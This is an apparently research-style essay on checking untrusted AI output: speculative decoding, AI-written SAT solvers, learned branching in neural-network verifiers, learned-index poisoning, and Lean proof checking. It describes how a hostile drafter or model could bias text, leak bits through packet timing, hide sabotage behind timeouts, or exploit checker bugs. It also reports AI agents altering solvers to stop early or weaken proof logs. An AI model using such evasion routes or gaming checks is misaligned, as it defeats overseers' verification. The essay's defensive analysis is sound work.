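Speculative decoding produces the text that a particular large language model would have written, but faster than that model could alone. A small, fast model called the drafter guesses the next few tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the large model's probabilities determine whether each guess is kept or replaced. The draft is the hint, and the trusted verifier is the large model together with the rule for accepting tokens. It is easy to specify what this verifier should compute because the goal is to match what the large model would have written. Two groups introduced the method independently in 2023, and widely used software for running language models now supports it.

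A large model normally needs one full pass for each token, because each token depends on the ones before it. If a drafter has guessed five tokens, a single pass gives the large model's probabilities at all five positions and the one after. On a lightly loaded machine, this takes about as long as a pass for one token, because most of the time is spent reading the model's weights from memory. The large model also adds one token of its own in every pass, which either replaces the first rejected guess or, if all the guesses are accepted, follows the last one. Each pass with five guesses therefore yields between one and six tokens.

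### Why the draft doesn't change the output

Language models usually choose the next token at random, according to their probabilities. Let *q*(*v*) be the probability that the drafter gives token *v*, and *p*(*v*) the large model's. The software draws a token from *q* and accepts it with probability min(1, *p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)). If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the residual distribution:

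*r*(*v*) = max(0, *p*(*v*) − *q*(*v*)) / *R*, where *R* = sum of max(0, *p*(*w*) − *q*(*w*)) over all tokens *w*

| Token | Drafter, *q* | Large model, *p* | Chance of acceptance | Residual, *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 60% | 40% | 2/3 | 0 |
| dog | 30% | 40% | 1 | 1/2 |
| fox | 10% | 20% | 1 | 1/2 |

In this example, "cat" comes out with probability 0.6 × 2/3, or 40%. The software rejects a draft 20% of the time and then picks "dog" or "fox" with equal probability, which raises "dog" from 30% to 40% and "fox" from 10% to 20%. All three probabilities match the large model's.

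The general proof, which Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, also give, is short. The chance of drawing *v* and accepting it is *q*(*v*) × min(1, *p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)), which equals min(*p*(*v*), *q*(*v*)). The chance of rejecting the draft is 1 minus the sum of these minimums. Since the values of *p* add up to 1, that is the sum of max(0, *p* − *q*), or *R*. The chance of rejecting the draft and then drawing *v* is therefore *R* × *r*(*v*) = max(0, *p*(*v*) − *q*(*v*)). Adding the two cases gives:

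min(*p*(*v*), *q*(*v*)) + max(0, *p*(*v*) − *q*(*v*)) = *p*(*v*)

After a rejection, the software discards the rest of the draft because the drafter generated it to follow the rejected token. Each new token then has the right distribution given the text before it, so the whole text does too.

The quantity *R* is the total variation distance between the two models' probabilities, and it determines the speed. In the example, a guess is accepted 80% of the time. If every guess had that chance, five guesses would yield about 3.7 tokens per pass.

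### Greedy decoding

Some systems use greedy decoding, which always takes the large model's most probable token. The software then accepts a guess only if it matches that token, and otherwise replaces it with that token. This rule does not use the drafter's probabilities. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Is Not Overhead*, prove that the output is identical to ordinary greedy decoding whatever the drafter proposes, even if it proposes many alternative continuations at once. At each position, the software either accepts the large model's choice from among the proposals or inserts it, so the same token appears either way. The proof requires the most probable token to lead the runner-up by more than the rounding error.

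With one team's drafter, a model that reads images ran up to 3.05 times faster. But a good draft can take more time to produce than it saves. When the team used a drafter half the size of the large model, each pass yielded 3.5 to 4.5 tokens, yet the system ran at 61% to 80% of its speed without a drafter.

When text is unpredictable, checking many more positions in parallel yields few extra tokens, even with a perfect drafter. *Speculative Decoding Speed-of-Light* (Pankratov and Alistarh, 2025) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that the number of tokens gained per pass grows only logarithmically with the number of positions checked. For example, if the next token is always a coin toss between two options, a tree of 63 positions yields six tokens per pass and a tree of 127 yields seven.

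### A drafter that misreports its probabilities

Unlike the greedy rule, the rule for random sampling uses probabilities *q* reported by the drafter, and its proof assumes that the draft token was drawn at random from *q*. Suppose there are two tokens, A and B, and both models are supposed to give each a probability of ½. A hostile drafter can report *q* = (½, ½) but always send A. The acceptance probability is min(1, ½/½) = 1, so the output is A every time instead of half the time.

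The same trick works for unlikely tokens. If the large model gives "yes" a probability of 0.1%, the drafter can also report 0.1% but send "yes" every time, and the rule will always accept it. The drafter could repeat this at each position to write almost any text to which the large model gives some probability. Setting the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero, as some systems do, leaves the drafter fewer tokens to choose from but still lets it choose among them.

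The trusted software can draw the token itself from the reported probabilities. Any *q* is then harmless, because the proof works for every *q*. Alternatively, the software can ignore the reported probabilities and treat the draft as a fixed guess. It accepts the drafted token A with probability *p*(A), and otherwise draws from the remaining tokens in proportion to their probabilities under the large model. A then appears with probability *p*(A), and any other token *v* with probability (1 − *p*(A)) × *p*(*v*)/(1 − *p*(A)) = *p*(*v*). In the two-token case, this restores the even split however the drafter chooses its guess, but lowers the acceptance rate from 100% to 50%. In the example with "cat", the best possible guess would be accepted 40% of the time instead of 80%.

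Both remedies fail if the drafter can predict the software's random numbers. Suppose the software accepts a fixed guess when a random number between 0 and 1 is below ½. A drafter that wants A sends A when it knows the number is below ½. Otherwise it sends B, which the software rejects in favor of A, so the output is again always A. The software must therefore draw its random numbers after receiving the draft, or keep them secret until then. The proof also assumes that the software computes the large model's probabilities correctly.

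### Making the text independent of the drafter

The standard guarantee covers only the probabilities of outputs, so replacing the drafter can change the text even if the random seed stays the same. Daliri and colleagues designed a method that prevents this. The software assigns a random number *u*(*v*) between 0 and 1 to every token *v*, then outputs the token with the smallest value of −ln *u*(*v*)/*p*(*v*), where *p*(*v*) is the large model's probability for *v*. This produces each token with exactly that probability. The drafter guesses which token the large model will output by applying the same formula to the same random numbers, with its own probability *q*(*v*) in place of *p*(*v*).

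The winning token depends only on the random numbers and the large model, so the drafter can be given the numbers in advance and still not influence the text. Each seed has only one valid output, so the drafter cannot choose among valid answers as Christiano's genie could. The trusted side must choose the seed, because a drafter that chose it could try many seeds and select among the resulting texts.

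Guesses match less often with this method than with standard speculative decoding. In the worst case, the acceptance rate falls from 1 − *R* to (1 − *R*)/(1 + *R*), or from 80% to 67% when *R* = 20%. The loss is usually smaller, and in the example with "cat" the rate is 78.6%. Daliri and colleagues tested the method on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, using drafters with 9 billion and 2 billion parameters. Both drafters led to the same text, whereas under standard speculative decoding the text changed with the drafter.

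*Gumbel-max List Sampling for Distribution Coupling with Multiple Samples* (Rowan, Phan and Khisti, 2025) extended the method to several drafts at once, with a weaker guarantee. The drafts can still affect the text, but two drafters that send the same drafts get the same distribution of outputs, so misreporting probabilities has no effect on that distribution. On math problems, the extended method yielded 4.78 tokens per pass with eight drafts, about the same as two methods without the guarantee. With a single draft, the method of Daliri and colleagues yielded 4.16, against 4.18 for standard speculative decoding.

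### Attacks on speed

Three studies from 2026 measured how much an attacker can slow down speculative decoding. In each, the attacker adds a short string to the prompt but can't alter either model or the software. To prepare the string, the attacker needs full access to a copy of the large model and varying degrees of access to the drafter.

*Mistletoe* (Sun, Dai and colleagues, May 2026) reports an attack on five drafting methods, tested on Vicuna models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The average number of tokens per pass fell by 27% to 29%, depending on the task, and the speed-up roughly halved. The speed figures are hard to interpret because several of the reported speed-ups without an attack are larger than the number of tokens per pass, which shouldn't happen if the large model runs equally efficiently with and without a drafter.

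*Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, July 2026) used math problems to prepare an adversarial string, and also tested it on code and news summaries. The main system paired a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a half-billion-parameter drafter. *Speedbumps* (Jones, Yuan and Maffeis, October 2026) tested seven drafting methods in a more realistic setting, where the attacker controls only a document that an application passes to the model, such as a news article.

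| Attack | Task | Tokens per pass | Change in speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May, Vicuna-13B | Math | 5.95 → 2.79 | −67% | Perplexity 2.5 → 49.2 |
| July, Qwen2.5 14B | Math | 6.03 → 3.68 | −36% | 82.1% → 80.2% correct |
| July, Qwen2.5 14B | Code | 5.89 → 3.97 | −31% | 82.9% → 68.3% correct |
| July, Qwen2.5 14B | Summaries | 2.54 → 2.03 | −19% | Overlap 20.4 → 4.3 |
| October, Vicuna-13B | Math | 5.93 → 4.60 | −20% | 26.5% → 17.6% correct |
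| October, Vicuna-13B | Summaries | 5.68 → 1.77 | −58% | Overlap 24.2 → 9.7 |

The May and October rows are for EAGLE-3, one of the fastest drafting methods. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, and overlap measures how closely a summary matches a reference summary, on a scale from 0 to 100.

The attack by Sun and colleagues raised perplexity twentyfold, which suggests that it did not preserve the quality of the output as they say it did. Wang and colleagues came closest to a hidden slowdown, with a string that made math problems take 62% longer and lowered accuracy by only two points, but it did much more harm to code and summaries. Jones and colleagues tried to keep the output normal by penalizing changes to it. In most of their tests, this recovered 70% to 93% of the lost accuracy but undid 66% to 95% of the reduction in tokens per pass. Most of the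 slowdown therefore came from making the large model write unusual text that the drafter failed to predict.

The fall in quality is consistent with the proof, which guarantees that the output matches what the large model would write in response to the same prompt. The string changes the prompt, and the large model would answer the changed prompt equally poorly without a drafter.

These experiments show that ordinary users can't count on the speed-up when someone else controls part of the input. They don't test a hostile drafter, which could slow the system without a special prompt by sending tokens that the large model is sure to reject. Each pass of the large model would then yield one token, as in ordinary decoding, and the drafting would be wasted. The prompt attacks give an idea of how much time this would add. In the worst average result that Jones and colleagues report, with random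 sampling, the system ran at 0.90 times its speed without a drafter, so the text took about 11% longer. Even with a hostile drafter, speculative decoding should therefore be only a little slower than ordinary decoding, provided that the software sets a time limit for the drafter.

An operator who bought only enough hardware to meet demand with a threefold speed-up would run short of capacity if the speed-up vanished. Jones and colleagues ran one request at a time, and note that on a busy server the wasted checking could also slow down other users' requests. Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring the acceptance rate and turning the drafter off when the rate drops sharply. This limits repeated attacks, although the first request still takes longer.

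### Looser rules for accepting tokens

Many systems give up the exact guarantee for more speed by accepting tokens that the standard rule would sometimes reject. *DIVERSED* (2026) describes a trade-off between fewer rejections and keeping the output's probabilities close to the large model's. *VIA-SD* (Xian, He and colleagues, 2026) discusses one such rule, which accepts a token whenever *p*(*v*) is at least (1 − *α*) × *q*(*v*), for a chosen tolerance *α*. With *α* = 0.4, the rule accepts all three tokens in the earlier example, so the output is "cat" 60% of the time, as it would be with the drafter alone, and the large model has no influence. The *VIA-SD* system, which also passes borderline tokens to a slimmed-down version of the large model, was 10% to 20% faster than strong competitors.

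Another rule, typical acceptance, keeps any token that is likely enough under the large model. This can improve results when the drafter is honest. When Jones and colleagues ran tests without an attack, Vicuna-13B solved 24% to 25% of the math problems with typical acceptance and about 20% with exact sampling. Typical acceptance probably helped by filtering out unlikely tokens, which brings the output closer to that of greedy decoding, which solved about 26.5%.

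*Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) compares performance on ordinary tasks and on security tests, which measure whether a model resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training) and instructions hidden in documents. As the rules for accepting draft tokens became looser, performance fell sooner and further on the security tests. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average speed-up was also smaller on the security tests, at 1.49 times compared with 1.79 times on ordinary tasks. A developer who measured only speed and ordinary accuracy could miss the loss of security.

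A hostile drafter can exploit a loose acceptance rule without misreporting anything. Suppose the rule accepts any token to which the large model gives a probability of at least 10%, and the large model would answer "no" 85% of the time and "yes" 15% of the time. A drafter that always proposes "yes" will get "yes" accepted every time, because the rule lets it choose among the acceptable tokens.

Looser rules don't always save time either. *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (2026) reports that they can make the output longer. If a rule yields 20% more tokens per pass but makes the answer 25% longer, the system needs about 4% more passes.

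### Rounding and near-ties

Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. A pass that checks several tokens often adds numbers in a different order from a pass that produces one. When the two most probable tokens are almost tied, this can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

The effect is common at bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many systems use to save memory. *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference* (Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets, 2026) compared a supposedly exact method with ordinary decoding on 1,190 prompts, and the outputs matched completely for only 45% of them. *FACT* (2026) reports much higher agreement for individual tokens. Given the same preceding text, the two methods chose the same token at 12,672 of 12,800 positions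 (99%), and all 128 exceptions were near-ties. The two results are compatible, because if 1% of tokens differed at random, only about 28% of 128-token texts would match throughout.

Outputs can differ between runs even without speculative decoding. Lee and colleagues ran their large model twice at bfloat16 without a drafter, and only 25 of 60 outputs were identical. With the drafter, 27 of 60 matched ordinary decoding. At 32-bit precision, all 60 matched in both tests. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) describes another solution, making every pass the same width with or without a draft. Drafted and undrafted outputs then agreed on all 100 prompts, and the drafted version needed 0.75 passes per token. But 66 of the 100 outputs differed from those of the usual one-token passes, so the operator has to adopt the fixed width as the new standard.

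Near-ties between tokens make faulty software harder to detect. *SpecPilot* (2026) points out that a test requiring identical outputs rejects correct systems, while a test of task accuracy can miss incorrect ones. For example, checking tokens with a lower-precision copy of the large model can change tokens that were not close to tied. *SpecPilot* therefore compares the probabilities of individual tokens with those from a trusted version.

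### Information in the timing

The guarantee covers which tokens come out but not when. Many services send text to the user as the model produces it, so a pass that yields four tokens creates a larger packet than a pass that yields one. Encryption hides the words but not the packet sizes. These sizes show where the drafter guessed well, which depends on the text.

*When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) shows that an observer can identify which prompt a user sent from patterns in the encrypted traffic, with over 50% accuracy. This worked even after the researchers padded every token to the same length, because the number of tokens in each packet still varied.

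A hostile drafter could also send messages this way deliberately. If it drafts four tokens per pass and can predict the large model well, it can control whether the pass yields one, two, three, four or five tokens by choosing where to insert a wrong token, if anywhere. This lets it send about 2.3 bits per pass to anyone watching the traffic, without changing the final text. Releasing tokens at a fixed rate would close this channel, much as Christiano's filter always replied after ten minutes, but users would lose some of the speedup.

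### When the large model is wrong

Speculative decoding checks whether the output matches the large model's, which can be wrong. Without an attack, the Qwen system that Wang and colleagues tested solved 82.1% of the math problems. Its wrong answers to the rest passed the same acceptance rule as its correct answers.

*SpecGuard* (2026) considers the case where the large model is the sabotaged one. The large model has a backdoor, meaning harmful behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a hidden trigger, and the drafter does not. The exact rule then replaces the drafter's harmless tokens with the large model's harmful ones. But the disagreement between the two models can serve as a warning. In tests on a Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters, one kind of trigger lowered the acceptance rate from 56% to 24%. Another raised it from 52% to 64%, so an alarm that responds only to a falling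 rate would have missed it.

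## Experiments on guided search and program verification

In speculative decoding, a bad draft wastes little time because every pass of the large model yields at least one token. An exact search has no such safeguard, because it ends only when the program has found a solution or proved that none exists. The order in which the program explores the possibilities can determine whether that takes a second or a century. Researchers have used AI models to choose that order and to write the search program.

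### Solvers written by language models

A satisfiability solver decides whether any assignment of true and false values meets a set of conditions, like the four conditions on *x* and *y* in the earlier example. Engineers use these solvers to check hardware designs and software. *AutoSAT* (2024) describes an early attempt to improve a small solver's rules of thumb with a language model. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) let AI agents rewrite whole solvers with tens of thousands of lines of code.

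The SATLUTION system started from five solvers that had entered the 2024 SAT Competition. In each of 70 cycles, one Claude model planned changes, another wrote them, and the new solver ran on 400 problems from that competition. The best version then solved 347 problems from the 2025 competition, which had played no part in its development. In the same tests, the human-designed winner of the 2025 competition solved 334. Each solver had 5,000 seconds per problem.

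If a solver finds an assignment, the checker plugs in the values. If the solver answers "no solution", it must keep a log of its reasoning. In the example, the conditions are "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". The solver tries making x false, finds that the first two conditions conflict, and logs the new condition "x". It then finds that the last two conflict when x is true, and logs a contradiction.

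A separate program checks the log line by line. To check the line "x", it assumes that x is false and follows the forced consequences. These contradict each other, so the line is valid and the checker can use it to check later lines. If the last line is a valid contradiction, the problem has no solution. The solver's reasons for trying x first don't appear in the log, so even a solver with hostile rules of thumb can't make a correct checker accept a false "no solution".

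SATLUTION's solvers write these logs in the DRAT format. Unlike the proofs that some of Philipp's checkers read, a DRAT log doesn't list the earlier conditions that each line depends on. The checker has to find them itself, so checking can take as long as solving, or longer. Yu and colleagues don't report how much time checking added, but they say the checks slowed development because they rejected many of the agents' changes.

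Over the 70 cycles, 11 versions crashed on some problems, 4 failed the checks on answers and proofs, and 9 were much slower. The system detected and discarded all of these. In an earlier 20-cycle trial, in which the agents had no written rules, 7 versions failed and 8 were much slower. Some of the agents' changes made the solver guess that a solution existed and stop early, and others weakened the proof log. Yu and colleagues withheld the competition's scoring formula from the agents for the first 33 cycles so that they wouldn't tune the solver to the score.

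No version that passed the checks gave a wrong answer on the competition problems. That is good evidence that the solver is reliable, but to guarantee the answer to a new problem, the user has to check the log for that problem too.

### Loop invariants

A program verifier tries to prove that a program meets a stated goal on every possible run. Loops are difficult because they can repeat any number of times, so verifiers usually rely on an invariant, a statement that is true every time the loop starts a new pass. Finding a useful invariant takes ingenuity, but checking one is often easy, so the finding is well suited to an untrusted model. *Lemur* (2023) describes an early system in which a language model proposes invariants and an ordinary verifier checks them.

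In one of its examples, a loop keeps adding 4 to a 32-bit number x, and the goal is to prove that x never equals 30. If x starts at 0, it returns to 0 after about a billion additions. A verifier could follow all of them, but with the right invariant it needs only three short checks: that the invariant is true at the start, that adding 4 preserves it, and that it rules out 30.

| Proposed invariant | True at the start | Preserved | Rules out 30 |
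|---|---|---|---|
| x leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| x is less than 30 | Yes | No, 28 becomes 32 | Yes |
| x is even | Yes | Yes | No |
| x is divisible by 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last proposal proves the goal. The verifier rejects the others, regardless of how confident the model's output sounds. "x is even" is true but too weak to prove the goal, though the verifier can keep it as a proven fact that might help later.

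*Lemur* also gives a rule for using a statement that may be false. If the statement's truth can't change during a run, the verifier can prove the goal twice, once assuming the statement is true and once assuming it is false. The two proofs cover every run, so the result doesn't depend on whether the model was right.

A hostile model can keep proposing plausible but useless invariants, so the designer has to limit the number of attempts. The user must also fix the program and the goal in advance, and the verifier must reject any unproved assumption. Otherwise, the model could assume that x is never 30 instead of proving it.

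How often AI models succeed at writing verified code depends heavily on the language. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, gives success rates of 27% in Lean (a language for machine-checked proofs), 44% in Rust (a mainstream programming language) and 82% in Dafny (which has a built-in verifier). Part of the gap is probably because Dafny hands many proof steps to an automatic solver, while a model writing Lean has to supply more of them itself. The speaker expected the rates to rise quickly, and they probably understate what the best models of late 2026 can do. A failure means the model produced nothing the verifier would accept, which wastes time and leaves the program unverified.

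All this assumes the verifier is right. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports tests of eight leading program verifiers on 912 tasks involving neural-network code in C. On average, they solved 11% of the tasks correctly and gave wrong verdicts on about 3%. The tests didn't involve model-written invariants, but a verifier that makes such mistakes without them can't safely check a model's work on the same kind of code.

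### Learned branching

Specialized verifiers analyze the network directly instead of its code. They typically check whether any small change to an image can change the label that the network gives it. In many networks, each neuron outputs its input if that is positive (on) and 0 otherwise (off). Once the verifier knows which neurons are on and which are off, the remaining calculation is simple arithmetic. But *N* neurons have up to 2^*N* combinations, so the verifier splits the problem into on and off cases for one neuron at a time and uses bounds to rule out whole branches.

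*Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) gives a small example of why the order matters. The network has two inputs, x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1. The first neuron outputs max(0, 2x₁), the second outputs max(0, x₁ − x₂), and the network outputs the second minus the first. The verifier has to determine whether the network's output can be −0.5 or lower.

If the verifier splits on the first neuron, x₁ is at most 0 in the "off" case. Then x₁ − x₂ is at most 0 too, so both neurons are off, the output is 0, and the branch is finished. If the verifier splits on the second neuron instead, x₁ is at most x₂ in the "off" case, but the first neuron could still be on or off, so the verifier has to split again. The answer is yes in either order, because x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0.7 give −0.6.

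A learned branching model only picks which neuron the verifier splits on next. The verifier still checks both the "on" and "off" cases, so this is seeding, and a bad pick can't make it miss a counterexample. In *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Lu and Kumar (2019) trained a model to imitate a slow method that tries every possible split before choosing one. The model roughly halved the number of branches and the running time compared with the best hand-designed rule. It also worked well on networks larger than those it had trained on.

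Swisa and Katz first trained their model to imitate hand-designed rules, then trained it by trial and error. They tested it on networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, using 180 questions about safety rules and 3,000 about small changes to the input. About 5% of these questions were used for training. The model reduced the average time by between 5.88% and 56.20%, depending on the setting and the rule it replaced. These averages count every run that reached the one-hour limit as exactly one hour, so they don't show how long the hardest questions would have taken.

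Hand-designed rules have also improved. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) added a step that examines the effects of possible splits before choosing one, without needing a trained model. Verifiers using this step solved up to 57% more problems.

If a model first branches on 20 neurons that have no bearing on the question, the verifier can end up with about a million copies of the original problem. Lu and Kumar expected their model to choose badly at times, so they let it keep learning during the search. That helps with accidental mistakes, but a model that deliberately wastes time would have no reason to learn from them.

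### Tests with hidden counterexamples

A bad split is harmless to the verdict only if the verifier calculates its bounds correctly. Bugs in these calculations are hard to notice, because a false report that a network is safe looks correct until someone finds a counterexample. In the field's annual competition in 2023, one verifier reported that every network in a set of image classifiers was safe. The reports later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver the verifier used.

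In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify known inputs but resist the usual searches for errors. They kept only the 206 flaws that a strong attack, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, failed to find. If a verifier reports that one of these cases is safe, it is wrong.

Three of the four verifiers tested gave false "safe" verdicts. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, used the same software library to calculate bounds. The library mishandled layers that average over patches of an image, because it always treated the distance between patches as equal to their width. The two verifiers' agreement was therefore weak evidence that their verdicts were correct, as with programs in N-version programming that share a bug. The library's developers have since fixed the bug.

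One of the affected networks had nine hidden counterexamples, and its results are also relevant to how safe seeding is. Zhou and colleagues ran both verifiers in two modes, one splitting on neurons and the other splitting the range of inputs.

| Verifier | False "safe" verdicts when splitting on neurons | When splitting on inputs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| NeuralSAT | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

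The way a correct verifier splits a problem affects only how long the check takes, but here the choice of splits changed the number of false verdicts. A hostile branching model that knew about such a bug might be able to steer the search toward it, so seeding can put the verdict at risk when the trusted base is faulty.

Competition organizers can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but a "safe" verdict comes with no certificate. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes scoring rules that give 10 points for a correct verdict, none for a timeout and −150 for an incorrect one. On a newer set of 60 problems with hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN received one penalty and NeuralSAT eight. Missing counterexamples are also penalized, so some of these penalties may not have been for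 false "safe" verdicts.

The verifier vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, took second place in the 2026 competition. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, against 3,164 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, and received no penalties. Here the untrusted model wrote the verifier itself. AI also wrote SATLUTION's solvers, but a separate program can check each of their proofs, while vibecheck's users have to rely on its record in tests. That record is good evidence against common bugs, but a hostile author could have made the program fail only on networks with some rare feature. Ladner and colleagues name proofs for "safe" verdicts as a long-term goal of the competition.

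Another weakness is that rounding can make a network behave differently on the machine that runs it than in the verifier's calculations. In the usual 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 2^53 twice gives 2^53, because the computer rounds each 1 away, while adding 1 + 1 first gives 2^53 + 2. Szász (2025) reports that no existing verifier fully accounted for such differences, and that an attacker can use them to build a backdoor into a network.

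### Attacks on learned indexes

Research on learned indexes, which use a model to predict where a record is in a sorted list, has examined sabotage more directly. In these studies, an attacker can add records that make positions harder to predict, but can't change the model directly. Lookups stay correct because the program always finishes with an ordinary search of the list.

The first such study, *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data* (2020), reports attacks that made the prediction error up to 3,000 times larger. With the doubling search described earlier, an error 3,000 times larger adds only about 23 comparisons. In *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026), an attacker who added 20% more records to a list of 1,000 slowed lookups by a factor of at most 1.6. Records added at random had almost no effect.

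Other designs limit the error, so an attack increases memory use instead. The PGM-index approximates the records' positions with a series of straight lines, each within a fixed number of places of every record it covers. Hostile records force it to use more lines. In *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index*, Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026) assumed that the attacker knows all the records and adds 10% more before the database builds the index. With a limit of 128 places, the attack multiplied the number of lines by between 1.5 and 120 on nine datasets of 200 million to 800 million records.

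The next table gives the results for the dataset where the attack worked best. The B+-tree is a standard index without a learned model, and the other two are learned indexes of different designs.

| Index | Size after the attack | Growth | Lookup time after the attack | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGM-index | 1.2 MB | 120× | 0.79 microseconds | 1.22× |
| PGM++ | 1.7 MB | 35,770× | 0.73 microseconds | 1.30× |
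| RMI | 0.19 MB | None | 0.72 microseconds | 1.33× |
| B+-tree | 15.6 MB | 1.1× | 0.80 microseconds | None |

The growth factors are so large because the learned indexes were tiny to begin with. After the attack, the PGM-index was no longer faster than the B+-tree, only about as fast, but it was still 13 times smaller. An operator who had set aside only enough memory for the original index would still run short.

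Sato and colleagues also calculated that, on the same dataset, no attack of this size could increase the number of lines by a factor of more than 196. The true worst case is therefore between 120 and 196. A bound like this is much more useful to an operator than a list of failed attacks, although it applies only to that dataset and that number of added records.

Indexes that reorganize themselves as records arrive give the attacker more options. Yang, Kornaropoulos and Cheng (2024), in *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes*, designed separate attacks on the memory use and running time of one such index, ALEX. *Poisoning Learned Index Structures* (2026) explains that these attacks make the program follow its slowest paths, whereas poisoning makes a model's predictions less accurate. An attack on one design may fail against another. Sato and colleagues note that inserting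 a run of consecutive values, which attackers have used against ALEX, adds few lines to a PGM-index because a single line can usually cover the whole run.

### Timeouts and deliberate delay

The final search in a learned index can't take longer than a search of the whole list. Solvers and neural-network verifiers have no such practical limit, so the experiments stop them after a set time, from 100 seconds in Zhou and colleagues' tests to an hour in Swisa and Katz's. If a check runs out of time, its result is "undecided".

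Ladner and colleagues describe a test in which the verifier α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about six image classifiers. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them (5%), including 14.3% of the questions about one classifier. Those runs used about 35 days of computing time without producing a verdict. On 60 questions chosen to include many difficult ones, the best verifier in the competition settled 38.

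A normal timeout rate of 5% could also hide sabotage. A hostile branching model could cause timeouts on the checks that would have exposed a dangerous network. If it did this to five extra checks in every 1,000, the rate would rise only to 5.5%, and the operator would probably blame difficult problems.

Giving half the computing time to a hand-designed rule, as in the fallback described earlier, would limit this. Every question the hand-designed rule settles within 500 seconds would still get an answer within 1,000, but the learned rule would fail on some questions it now settles. In Swisa and Katz's experiments, the hand-designed rule made the first three splits and the model made all the rest.

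The published speedups come from models trained to save time, so they provide little evidence of how much time a hostile model could waste. Researchers could measure this by adapting an existing method. Swisa and Katz penalized their model according to how much of the remaining search each split made the verifier do. Rewarding the model for the same thing would train it to waste the verifier's time, and researchers could then count how many more questions end in a timeout.

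## Field evidence on whether AI-written proofs can deceive a proof checker

Those experiments used models trained to help the verifier. In 2026, by contrast, several people tried to fool Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Some succeeded, usually with an AI model's help.

Lean is a good test of the design because so much now depends on it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) shows how large formal proofs can be. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about packing spheres, took people about 20 work-years and has about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. A month later OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and about 45% of them came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Few people will read that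 much code, so most readers have to rely on the checker.

### A small kernel

A model can write a Lean proof in any way, including with tactics, which are commands that search for proof steps or simplify formulas. Lean's elaborator turns the result into a proof term, a complete record of the reasoning that serves as the certificate. The kernel, a much smaller program, then checks the term. The Lean Language Reference explains that the kernel does nothing else, so a faulty tactic can't get a false theorem accepted.

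*Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's chief architect, gives a small example. A number *n* is odd if there is a whole number *k* with *n* = 2*k* + 1. To prove that 3 is odd, a model has to supply *k*. Lean's kernel accepts the proof if the model supplies 1, but rejects it if the model supplies 2, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5.

A kernel has a soundness bug if it accepts a proof of a false statement. One such proof makes the kernel useless against a hostile model, because any statement follows from a contradiction. Bug hunters therefore try to prove a statement called False, which should have no proof. If the kernel accepts a proof of False, one or two more lines are enough to make it accept the Riemann hypothesis, or its negation.

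### Treating the proof as hostile

In January 2026, *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warned that AI models rewarded for accepted proofs would learn to exploit flaws in proof checkers. It noted that the proof language Agda had 9 open and 74 closed reports of proofs of False. One commenter replied that Lean's weaknesses came from a lack of effort, not any fundamental difficulty, and that its kernel had no known holes.

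The commenter was more worried about the code around the kernel. A Lean file can run programs while Lean processes it. It can also redefine Lean's syntax, so that a line that looks like an ordinary theorem means something else. A malicious file could alter the user's copy of Lean.

The manual's chapter on checking proofs, *Validating a Lean Proof*, distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to trick the user or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. This means that a user who hasn't reviewed a model's code should choose a check that works even if the model tried to cheat, without implying that most models do.

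The simpler checks don't meet that standard. Check marks in the editor show that the kernel accepted a proof, but the proof may depend on an unfinished one elsewhere. Listing the proof's axioms (the statements it assumes without proof) reveals this. Another tool rechecks the stored proof with the kernel, which catches code that bypassed the kernel the first time. But that tool doesn't verify the format of the stored files, and hostile code can write invalid ones.

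For possibly malicious proofs, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. The user states the theorem, without a proof, in a trusted file. Comparator builds the model's proof in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do to the rest of the computer, and exports the proof term as plain data. It then runs the kernel on this data outside the sandbox, in a process that never runs the model's code, and checks that the proved theorem matches the user's.

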